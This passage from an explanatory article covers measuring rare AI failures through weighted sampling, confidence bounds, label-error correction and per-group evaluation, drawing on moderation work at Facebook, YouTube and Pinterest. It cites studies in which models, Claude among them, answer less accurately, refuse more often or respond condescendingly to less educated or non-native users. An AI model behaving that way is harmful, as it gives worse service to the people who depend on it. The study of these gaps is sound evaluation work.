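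A sample of views also includes violations that the company missed. Facebook listed four ways people come to see harmful content: the company may find it only after people have seen it, take time to review it, review it and wrongly leave it up, or never find it. Counts of removed posts cover only cases where the company acted. Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024) that such a count can rise because there is more hate speech or because moderators are removing more of it.

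A chatbot's answer normally has one reader, so a random sample of answers is also a random sample of views. Weighting by views matters more for AI output that many people see, such as a summary at the top of search results.

YouTube publishes a similar figure, which it calls the violative view rate. It stood at 0.18% in early 2021, or about one view in 550, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points, according to Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned. (The review's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, apparently by confusing it with the margin of error.)

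### Pinterest's daily measurement

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to label a uniform random sample, but when violations are rare, the sample must be very large. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes this problem at YouTube. To estimate prevalence to within 20% of the true value, the sample must include roughly 100 violating videos, but for the rarer policies a uniform sample usually contained no violations. The invented assistant fails in 0.02% of conversations, so finding 100 failures would take about 500,000 labels.

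The image-sharing platform Pinterest has a cheaper method, which it has run every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Pinterest's existing safety models give each post a risk score for a particular policy. The system then gives the post a sampling weight

w = C × (s + ε),

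where C is the number of views that day, s is the risk score and ε is a small positive number. The ε keeps every post in the running, including those that look harmless. Posts without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

The system draws a fixed number of posts each day, between 10,000 and 100,000 in Pinterest's examples. A post's chance of selection, p, is proportional to its weight. A language model reads each selected post along with an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and labels the post without using the risk score. It also gives a short reason and a level of confidence.

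The sample now contains far too many risky posts, so the next step is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With Y = 1 for a violating post and Y = 0 for any other, the estimated prevalence is

sum of (C × Y / p) ÷ sum of (C / p),

taken over the sampled posts. Because p is roughly proportional to C × s, each post ends up counting in proportion to 1/s. If one post has a risk score of 0.5 and another has 0.01, the second is 50 times less likely to enter the sample per view, and counts 50 times as much when it does. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't push it systematically up or down. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by up to 63%, while the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

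Pinterest computes a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the weighted results. It also uses bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the day's data to see how much the estimate changes. This helps identify days when a few heavily weighted posts determine the result.

Before Pinterest starts reporting on a policy, it checks that the language model's prevalence estimate is close enough to one based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. After that, reviewers label a random part of each day's sample, and experts periodically test the model on a fresh set of cases. These checks are needed because models differ a great deal. On one policy, the share of violations Claude Opus 4.6 found was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher.

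In three policy areas, weighting the sample by both risk and views found 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating posts per sample as weighting by views alone. A language model labelled posts about 15 times faster than human reviewers and cost less than a tenth as much. Analysts can also break down the same sample by country or by part of the app, although small groups may have too few cases for reliable estimates.

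A sample with more violations doesn't always give a better estimate. In Pinterest's simulation, multiplying views by the risk score cut the width of the interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power brought violations to 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-risk posts had very large weights. Pinterest keeps its real prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can't tell how narrow its intervals are in absolute terms.

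### How to spend 10,000 labels

The same idea works with two groups. Stratified sampling draws a set number of cases from each group and weights the results by each group's share of all cases. Suppose the invented assistant has a classifier that marks 50,000 of the week's conversations as suspicious. These contain 1,500 failures, a rate of 3%. The other 9.95 million contain the remaining 500, a rate of 0.005%. Suppose also that the operator can label 10,000 conversations and, for now, that every label is correct.

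If a group has N conversations and a failure rate r, and the operator labels n of them, the standard error of its estimated number of failures is

N × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. It is smallest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to N × √(r(1 − r)), a rule called Neyman allocation.

| Split of the labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error, as a share of the true total | Share of variance from unflagged conversations |
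|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 50 | about 9,950 | 71% | 25% |
| Even split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 99% |
| Neyman split | about 1,080 | about 8,920 | 40% | 89% |

The best split puts nearly nine-tenths of the labels on unflagged conversations because there are so many of them, even though they almost never fail. Under this Neyman split, the unflagged part contributes a standard error of about 750 failures, and the flagged part only about 260. Even if the operator could label every flagged conversation without taking labels from the unflagged part, most of the uncertainty would remain.

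Liu derives the equivalent rule for individual items, which is to sample each in proportion to its weight in the total times the square root of its chance of violating. A flagged conversation is about 600 times as likely to contain a failure as an unflagged one, so it should be about 24 times as likely to be sampled. Pinterest multiplies by the risk score instead of its square root, but this doesn't contradict Liu, because a risk score isn't necessarily a probability.

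Barnett's review contains a similar calculation for a made-up population resembling YouTube's. The lowest-risk group has 80% of the views and only a fifth of the violating views, yet the best split gives it 52% of the 4,000 daily labels. Using nine groups instead of five reduced the standard error only slightly, from 0.054 to 0.052 percentage points.

A better classifier would help much more. If it caught 1,900 of the assistant's 2,000 failures while flagging the same number of conversations, the standard error under the best split would fall from 40% to about 21%. With the current classifier, narrowing the 95% interval to plus or minus 20% would take about 150,000 labels. That is less than a third of what a uniform sample needs, but it is still a lot for people to read, so a language model should probably do the labelling.

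A standard error of 40% also doesn't show how unevenly the estimate would vary. The 8,920 unflagged labels contain 0.45 failures on average. About 64% of the time they contain none, and the estimate comes out near 1,500. When they contain one, that conversation represents about 1,115 others and raises the estimate to around 2,600. An operator who drew a new sample each week could see the estimate rise by three-quarters and fall back with no change in the system.

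The calculated interval is also misleading in weeks when the unflagged sample contains no failures, because the usual formula then estimates that part's failure rate as exactly zero, with a standard error of zero. Liu found a milder form of the problem in a simulation where the low-risk group was expected to yield 6.7 violations. About a third of the time it yielded five or fewer, and the calculated standard error was then at least 9% too small. Concentrating labels on risky items makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer labels for the part where violations are hardest to find.

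Bad actors may also learn what the classifier misses and switch to it. Liu suggests drawing part of the sample, typically 10% to 50%, by ordinary random sampling instead of by weight. If that share is 20%, no item can count more than five times as much as it would in a purely random sample. This limits how much wrong scores can distort the estimate.

### When a sample contains no violation

Some violations are so rare that even a well-designed sample often finds none. Facebook researchers had to measure violations with a prevalence between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, using roughly 1,000 new labels a day for each policy. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes their solution, which is to report an upper bound on prevalence. Given the model and the data, there is a 97.5% chance that the true prevalence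 is at or below this bound.

Facebook had previously used bootstrapping to calculate confidence intervals for the violation rate, but this method fails when the sample contains no violations. Every redrawn sample also contains none, so the method puts the upper bound at zero.

The simpler of the two replacements is called Bucketed-Beta-Binomial. It sorts all content into K buckets by classifier score, usually between five and ten. The analyst then adds 1/K of an imaginary violation and 1/K of an imaginary harmless item to the labels in each bucket. This amounts to a mild prior belief that no bucket has a rate of exactly zero. If a bucket has v violations and h harmless items, its violation rate then follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion:

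rate ~ Beta(1/K + v, 1/K + h).

The method weights each bucket's mean and variance by its share of the content and adds them up. Its upper bound is 1.96 standard deviations above the combined mean. Facebook could run the whole calculation as a database query.

Suppose the invented assistant's conversations are split into two buckets, flagged and unflagged, and the sample contains 32 failures in the flagged bucket and none in the other. The usual formula estimates 1,480 failures with an upper bound of about 1,990, just below the true figure of 2,000. Bucketed-Beta-Binomial adds half an imaginary failure to each bucket and estimates about 2,060 failures, with an upper bound of about 3,690.

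The bound depends heavily on that imaginary half-failure. The method would use a fifth of a failure for five buckets, which would lower the upper bound to about 2,800. The rule of three allows up to about 3,350 failures in the unflagged part alone. Because the prior strongly affects the result when a sample contains no failures, an operator who publishes an upper bound should say which prior they used.

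The second method, Bucketed-Gaussian Process, assumes that content with similar scores has similar violation rates. It can therefore use labels from neighbouring buckets to help estimate the rate in a bucket with few labels, which allows it to use 100 narrow buckets instead of five or ten. It takes more computation but follows changes in the violation rate more closely.

Torabi and colleagues tested both methods on simulated labels based on two real policies. For a policy with a prevalence of 3 in 10,000, the new methods' upper bounds were too low about 2.5% of the time, as intended, once they had more than 20,000 labels. Bootstrapping's bounds were too low more often, and with fewer labels they were far too low. For a policy with a prevalence of 26 in 10,000, no method was accurate with 30,000 labels; the new methods needed 50,000 and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. Violations of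 both test policies were more common than those the methods were designed for, so the results give only indirect support for using the methods at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a uniform sample of 30,000 would contain 0.3 violations on average.

Facebook combined 30 days of samples to collect 30,000 labels. Its experts considered this the longest window that would still let them notice a major change. An operator worried about a sudden failure faces the same trade-off, since a longer window gives a tighter bound but makes any change within it harder to see.

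Combining days also assumes that a given score means the same thing throughout the window. Wu and Resnick (2024) examine this problem in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* for prevalence estimates that rely on a classifier. These estimates are unbiased only if certain relationships between scores and true labels stay stable between the calibration data and the new data.

Pinterest relies on such stability when it compares versions of its product. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company calculates the prevalence in each score bucket once, from its daily labels, and reuses the results for about 100 experiments a day. In roughly 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. But in an experiment that filtered out posts with high scores, the method estimated reductions of 27% and 36% in two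 kinds of content, while direct labelling found 19% and 24%. The filter used the same score as the method, which may explain the overestimates. An AI operator should expect similar errors after a model update, because the old classifier may score the new model's failures differently.

### Estimating what a detector misses

An operator who knows how many failures a detector missed can also calculate its recall. It is fairly easy to estimate how many failures the detector caught by checking a sample of its flags, but the missed failures are hard to estimate because they are scattered through all the traffic it didn't flag.

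Wei and colleagues were responding to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall, since literal accuracy is almost meaningless when violations are rare. In their test, a simple keyword filter was right about nearly 95% of 1.7 million news comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

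They then simulated estimating the filter's recall. A separate classifier sorted the comments that had passed the filter into bins of equal size by predicted toxicity. Annotators, simulated with the dataset's existing labels, checked a small pilot sample from each bin to see how much the labels varied. Most of the remaining labels went to the bins where they would reduce the error most. Compared with random sampling, this cut the number of labels needed for an equally precise estimate by up to half, but it saved almost nothing when the setup was poorly chosen. In particular, using too many bins wasted labels on pilot samples.

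The researchers also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. It reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. In the legal advice community, for example, the number fell from 7,591 to 5,027. The classifier was trained on a different community, so the method still reduced the number of labels when the conversations were somewhat different from the training data.

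Estimated recall ranged from 10% in the politics community to 84% in the legal advice community. Both figures are upper limits, because the team could not see the removed comments and assumed they were all personal attacks. That assumption is especially doubtful for legal advice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

Personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments in these communities, so they were far more common than the invented assistant's failures. The assistant's classifier has a true recall of 75%. Suppose the operator labels 8,920 unflagged conversations. The estimated recall is 100% if they find no failures, about 57% if they find one, and about 40% if they find two. No possible result is close to 75%, so an operator in this position should report a range.

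### When wrong labels outnumber real failures

All the calculations for the assistant so far have assumed perfect labels. Liu makes the same assumption about YouTube's reviewers, and Barnett did not evaluate the quality of their work. But when failures are rare, false alarms outnumber real failures among a detector's flags, and they also inflate a measured failure rate.

If a labeller has recall r and wrongly marks a share f of sound cases as failures, a true rate θ will appear as

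measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose 0.02% of the assistant's conversations contain a failure, and a language model labels them with 90% recall but wrongly flags one sound conversation in 1,000. The measured failure rate would be about 0.12%, six times the true rate. By contrast, a labeller that missed half of the failures but raised no false alarms would be wrong by only a factor of two.

Weighting can make the false alarms more noticeable. Under the best split of 10,000 labels, the model would wrongly mark about nine of the 8,920 unflagged conversations as failures. Each would represent about 1,115 others, so the estimate would include around 10,000 failures that never happened.

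The standard remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which rearranges the equation:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

For the assistant this gives (0.118% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.02%, the true failure rate. But f has to be known very precisely. If the operator estimates it from 10,000 conversations that people have confirmed to be sound, about ten will have wrong marks, give or take three. Within that range, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from below zero to 0.055%, nearly three times the true rate. Reducing the uncertainty to a tenth of the true rate would take about 2.5 million confirmed conversations.

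The validation cases also have to resemble the sample. If the model makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen posts, an error rate measured on a convenient set of examples will give the wrong correction. Pinterest therefore estimates r and f from cases drawn the same way as its daily sample. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure, but corrects it when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the model's disagreement with human reviewers becomes large enough to look like a trend.

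For the assistant, it would be easier to have people reread every conversation the model marks as a failure, which is about 40 conversations in a sample of 10,000 split the best way. Careful reviewers would remove nearly all the false alarms, and the failures the model missed would lower the estimate by only about 10%. Similarly, when Pinterest's figures jump, it has experts check the positive cases with the most influence on the result before it accepts that the change is real.

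Some supposed false alarms may be worth listing separately. Dobi and colleagues say that most of Pinterest's are posts that come close to violating its policy, so a rise in them may still mean that users are seeing worse content.

Slow reviews can bias the figure in the other direction. Liu warns that if violating videos take longer to confirm, an estimate that leaves out unfinished cases will be too low. YouTube waits until 14 days after a quarter ends to use the reviewers' verdicts. Estimates for AI agents could easily have a similar bias, since their longest and most complicated tasks are presumably the slowest to review.

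### A tiny rate that reaches many people

Even a perfectly measured prevalence doesn't show an operator how many people a problem reaches. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook, raised this with the company's leaders after consulting for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg about the gap between the company's prevalence figures and what users said in surveys. The email appears in the documents he gave the US Senate, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023).

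The main survey ran in the summer of 2021 and covered about 238,000 users, according to The Record. Slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, show that the survey listed 22 kinds of bad experience and asked each person about five of them, chosen at random. 51.6% of respondents reported at least one of their five in the previous seven days.

The 22 experiences behind that figure included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so the results for particular harms are more informative. Bejar told senators in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within a week. The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* reports that 26% of users under 16 had witnessed hostility towards someone because of their race, religion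 or identity.

Wei and colleagues quote Facebook's published prevalence of hate speech as about 2 in 1,000. The two figures come from different platforms and use different definitions, but they would be consistent even if they measured the same thing. At 0.2% per view, a person has a 26% chance of seeing some hate speech in about 150 independent views, and many teenagers probably see that many posts in a day.

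Counting in different units explains only part of the gap. Prevalence also covers only content that breaks the written rules, and Bejar told Zuckerberg that nobody at the company knew how much of the content that upset people broke them. He gave the example of a comment on his daughter's video about cars that told her to "get back to the kitchen", which broke no rule. When he ran Facebook's earlier work on user safety, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate policy.

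A sample can also miss harm by leaving out the places where it happens. In the Instagram survey, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances said it happened in private messages. A sample of posts from public feeds would miss those cases. Counting user reports would have been worse, since by Bejar's figures only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it.

Surveys also have weaknesses. According to Claims Journal (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. People may misremember when something happened or understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to reduce timing errors by offering "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" as a separate answer. People who respond may also differ from those who don't.

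The survey also shows how easily an analyst can use the wrong denominator. Bejar told Zuckerberg by email that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances, almost twice the revised figure. According to his notes, the 24.4% was a share of the users that age who had had some bad experience, not of everyone that age. According to Instagram's slides, 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds had had a bad experience, and 24.4% of 54.1% is about 13%, which matches the revised figure.

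Dobi and colleagues suggest reporting "user reach" alongside prevalence. User reach is the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating post. They propose sampling users first and then some of each user's views, but leave the details to future work. The main difficulty is that labelling a few of each person's views will miss most of the people who saw only one violation.

Someone who has ten conversations a week with the invented assistant, each with a 0.02% chance of failure, has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a year. If failures kept affecting the same people, as they did with Claude's sticky routing, the chance would be lower for most users, but a random sample of conversations would not reveal the difference.

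## Evaluating small groups separately

A random sample includes the fewest cases from the smallest groups, and often none. In a stratified evaluation, the operator tests and reports on each group separately, using enough cases from each to draw conclusions about it. Pinterest and YouTube weight their samples to get one accurate total, whereas a stratified evaluation is meant to give a usable result for every group, including those too small to affect the total.

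### Choosing the groups and the number of cases

An operator should choose the groups before looking at the results, so that chance patterns don't influence the choice. The easiest groups to use are those already recorded in the logs, such as tool, language, platform and customer. Past failures suggest others. For example, Claude's memory bug is a reason to test sessions with a long pause separately. Some groups can also be too broad. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes research in which models did consistently worse on Indian languages typed in Roman letters than on the same languages in their own scripts, so "Hindi" may need to be split into two groups.

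The number of cases depends on the difference the operator wants to detect. To compare rates p₁ and p₂ in two groups, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 5% rate from a 1% rate takes about 280 cases in each group.

If the operator already knows that the normal failure rate is 1%, 110 cases from the group are enough, with four or more failures counting as a warning. The warning would go off 80% of the time for a group that fails in 5% of cases, and 2.5% of the time for a group that fails in 1%. For the invented assistant's rare tool, 110 cases are easy to find in the logs.

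Equal quotas are a simple way to guarantee a minimum sample from each group. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) aimed for 600 prompts on each of four topics, divided equally among the subtopics, and used every available prompt where a subtopic had too few. An overall rate calculated from such a test needs the usual sampling weights.

The results should show each group's number of cases, number of failures, and failure rate with a confidence interval. They should also show the worst group's results next to the average. If the rare tool fails in 14 of 280 cases, its failure rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%.

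Intervals also discourage people from ranking groups when the data don't show a clear difference. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. The intervals are roughly 3% to 15% for Tagalog and 6% to 20% for Swahili, so the results don't show which is worse. Across the five languages other than English, the model gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375. This is much stronger evidence of a gap with English, though the 375 tests aren't independent because each language used the same 75 requests.

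### When a group has too few cases

Small groups tend to rank at the top or bottom of any league table. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) scores how well language models advise on students with challenging behaviour, and breaks down the results of 11 models by region. The overall success rate was 45.9%. Africa, with two entries, had the highest rate at 63.6%, and Latin America, with seven, had the lowest of any named region at 38.7%. *TutorCaseBench* warns against reading much into these comparisons.

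Partial pooling reduces this noise by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall rate. The pull is strong for a group with few cases and weak for a group with many. In its simplest form,

pooled rate = (failures + k × overall rate) / (cases + k),

where k is the number of imaginary cases, failing at the overall rate, that the analyst adds to each group. Facebook's Bucketed-Beta-Binomial method uses the same device but adds less than one imaginary case per bucket. The analyst should estimate k from the data, with a small k if the groups differ widely and a large one if they are similar.

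Suppose the overall rate is 1% and k is 100.

| Cases | Failures | Raw rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 280 | 14 | 5% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 4.8% |

If the group in the second row really does fail 5% of the time, pooling has hidden the failure the operator was looking for. An operator who investigated only groups with a pooled rate of at least 3% would need to see at least three failures in 20 cases before investigating. A group with a true rate of 5% would produce fewer than three 92% of the time.

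An operator who looks beyond the pooled calculation's single estimate can still see signs of a problem. With one failure in 20 cases, the calculation gives a chance of about one in eight that the true rate is above 3%. Pooling similar groups also helps, because the estimate for a rarely used tool then uses data from other tools instead of from ordinary conversation. But pooling can't replace missing evidence, and for a group that matters, it is better to collect another 100 or so cases.

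### When there are too many groups

Testing many groups produces false discoveries. Suppose 20 groups all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the operator tests 100 cases from each. There is an 81% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 3% or more. The group with the highest measured rate is a sensible one to investigate next, but that measurement is a poor estimate of its true rate.

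The best remedy is usually to test the suspicious groups again on fresh cases. Suppose an operator has 100 groups, of which five fail 5% of the time and 95 fail 1% of the time. Testing 110 cases from each group and flagging those with at least four failures will catch about four of the bad groups, along with two or three sound ones. The operator then tests 200 new cases from each flagged group and confirms those with at least six failures. This second test confirms 94% of the flagged bad groups and only 1.6% of the flagged sound ones. The final list will therefore rarely include a sound group, but it will typically lack one of the five bad groups because the first test missed it.

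When no fresh cases are available, the operator has to use a statistical correction instead. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts from each group's p-value, the chance that a sound group would look at least this bad. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/m, where q is the share of false discoveries the operator will accept on average. It then flags that group and every group ranked before it. With 100 groups and q at 10%, a p-value of 0.001 would be enough to flag the top-ranked group, while the fifth would normally need 0.005 or less.

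Strict corrections for multiple comparisons make it easier to miss a group in which the AI misbehaves. A false alarm during screening requires only a few hundred more test cases, so an operator looking for serious failures should probably use a loose threshold for screening and a stricter one for confirmation.

### When attributes combine

Twenty languages, ten tools, five types of account and four age bands make 39 groups when counted separately, and 4,000 when every combination is its own group. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 2.5 per combination on average. Testing 110 cases from each combination would take 440,000 cases.

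Some failures appear only when particular user traits are combined. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short fictional or anonymised biography of the user before each test question. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners, both close to its 3.6% without any biography. It refused 10.9% from less educated foreigners, although adding the separate effects of education and origin would have predicted about 3.5%. If one in 20 foreign users were less educated, the refusal rate for all foreign users would be 4.1%, close to the rate without a biography.

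A reasonable compromise is to test every pair of attributes and only a few larger combinations. The example above has 490 pairs, and each conversation counts towards six of them. Evaluators can add a larger combination when they have a specific reason to suspect it, such as a user complaint. Partial pooling can also use data on the separate attributes to estimate results for a combination with few cases, but for Claude's refusals this would have pulled the estimate towards the wrong answer.

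### Groups that nobody has labelled

Evaluating groups separately requires records that show which group each case belongs to, and in cases of hidden stratification the records don't show this. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the effect of hidden stratification in several sets of X-rays.

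The most worrying example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition above one without it, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. Precision was 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

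A hip-fracture model had a similar weakness. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of the fractures and roughly a third of those it missed. Rarity didn't always explain poor performance. A model tested on X-rays of bones and joints did better than average on images showing metal hardware, which were only 11% of the abnormal cases. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of them and had unreliable labels.

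Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. A specialist can define and label the subgroups in advance, but this works only for those the specialist thinks of. A specialist can also look for patterns in the errors, which is how the team noticed the chest drains, but a pattern is easy to miss when it appears in very few errors. The third way is to have a program search for the groups.

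The program used k-means clustering to group images by how similar the model's internal representations of them were. It then picked one cluster with many errors and one with few. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely differed in the subgroups that mattered (29% against 26% for hardware, and 12% against 8% for joint disease). The search also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so it could not have isolated a very small group.

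Later methods use more elaborate versions of the same search. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variations that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a scanner produced the image. If those variations cause the errors, the network's internal features may no longer contain enough information for these methods to group the affected images together. Methods that look for unusual images can also fail, because a subtle change can harm performance without making an image look unusual.

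Better records don't fully solve this. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures often don't correspond to the information developers have, and that many training methods for protecting the worst-served group need to know the groups first. An automatic search is therefore best used to suggest groups for a person to examine. Because the search compares many possible groups, anything it finds needs a fresh test.

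### Language and the user's background

Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study gives direct evidence that language models can treat users differently because of who they seem to be. The team put 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, along with user biographies that varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin.

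Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when it was given no user biography. With a biography, it scored about 92% for less educated Americans, 91% to 93% for highly educated Iranians and about 80% for less educated Iranians. GPT-4's score fell from 96% to between 93% and 94% for less educated users from the three countries in the test. Among the Claude responses they checked by hand, the researchers also found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

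These results are too consistent to be false discoveries. Accuracy was significantly lower for less educated users than in the version with no biography in 25 of 36 comparisons at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce about two such results. For highly educated users, accuracy was significantly lower in five of 36 comparisons, four of them for Claude with Iranian users.

The size of the gaps is less certain. Each type of user had only one or a few biographies, so 1,000 questions give a precise result for each fictional person but much weaker evidence about the group. In a second experiment with different wording, Claude's score for a less educated Iranian was 69%, and GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Some biographies were also close to caricature, and real users rarely introduce themselves before asking a question.

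Newer studies avoid some of these problems. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) started from real requests that users had written in Chinese. A model translated these into English at different levels of fluency, and 5,000 versions were given to 34 open-weight models. Several aspects of fluency were each rated on a four-point scale. A one-point rise in one aspect went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.21 points, so several aspects of poor English together could lower answer quality as much as switching to a much smaller model. One of the aspects that mattered most was how well the request developed its content, which isn't purely a matter of language. A model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55).

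*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tested models on questions rewritten in the styles of different personas. Of the 14 personas for which the models performed worst, nine had less than a high school education and four were elderly.

Which group looks worst can depend on what counts as a failure. In Haq and Saldías's study, Google's Gemma-3-12B failed to complete a simple sentence 1,743 times. Of these failures, 38 were outright refusals, and users who said they were white received the most, with 15. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and users who said they were Black received 630 of them. Users who wrote in African American English or Singapore English without stating an identity received far fewer evasions than users who stated one. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. Haq and Saldías used only one wording of the instruction for each dialect,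 so the effect of the dialect is hard to separate from the effect of the particular sentence.

The strongest models now perform nearly as well in other languages as in English, but cheaper models do not. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each current Claude model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test in 14 other languages, as a percentage of the same model's English score. All four models score lowest in Yoruba.

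| Model | Average of the 14 languages | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.3% | 87.0% |

Relative scores understate the gap that users experience. If Haiku scored 90% in English, it would score 78% in Yoruba, and its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%. An operator who moves routine traffic to a cheaper model could therefore hurt Yoruba speakers much more than the average suggests.

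Gaps between languages are larger on harder or more open-ended tasks. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test, finds that models consistently do better in English than in African languages. Wolof, Twi and Yoruba are among the weakest, although GPT-5.2 is well ahead of the other models. *TukaBench* (2026), which tests safeguards in African languages, finds large improvements in newer models, but GPT-5.2 still had a combined failure rate of 43% on one set of requests in Amharic.

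For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked two fluent Hausa speakers to score 128 answers from six models in a small medical test in English and Hausa. The only frontier model averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and the reviewers judged none of its answers harmful. If the answers were split evenly across models and languages, that model gave only about ten in Hausa, so its true rate of harmful answers in Hausa could still be as high as one in four.

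English isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of those configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. An operator who tested only the languages that seemed likely to be weak would have missed the worst group in those 22 configurations.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

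In one documented case from content moderation, a company served two language groups badly while its overall figures looked good. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) reported that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook had fallen for the third quarter in a row, to 0.05% of views. In 12 of 13 policy areas, the company had found more than 90% of the content it acted on before any user reported it.

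That quarter included the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta later commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation during the crisis, and BSR published its findings in September 2022. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had probably left up more violating content in Hebrew. It had an automatic classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias.

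"Arabic" was also too broad a group. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, and that Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Those reviewers' decisions then became training data, so the classifiers would have reproduced the reviewers' mistakes.

Facebook's headline figures could not have revealed the wrongful removals. Prevalence doesn't rise when moderators delete an innocent post. The share of content found before users report it can even go up, because it includes mistaken automatic removals. Too much removal in one language and too little in another can also partly cancel out in a total.

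The evidence has limits. Meta had prevalence figures for the Arabic-language market but not for individual countries, so BSR could not say how much content Meta should have removed. More violations in one language would also lead to more reviews in that language and probably more mistakes per user, even if reviewers were equally accurate in both languages. Meta had no specific measure of what it failed to remove. It also didn't record whom hate speech targeted, so it could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased.

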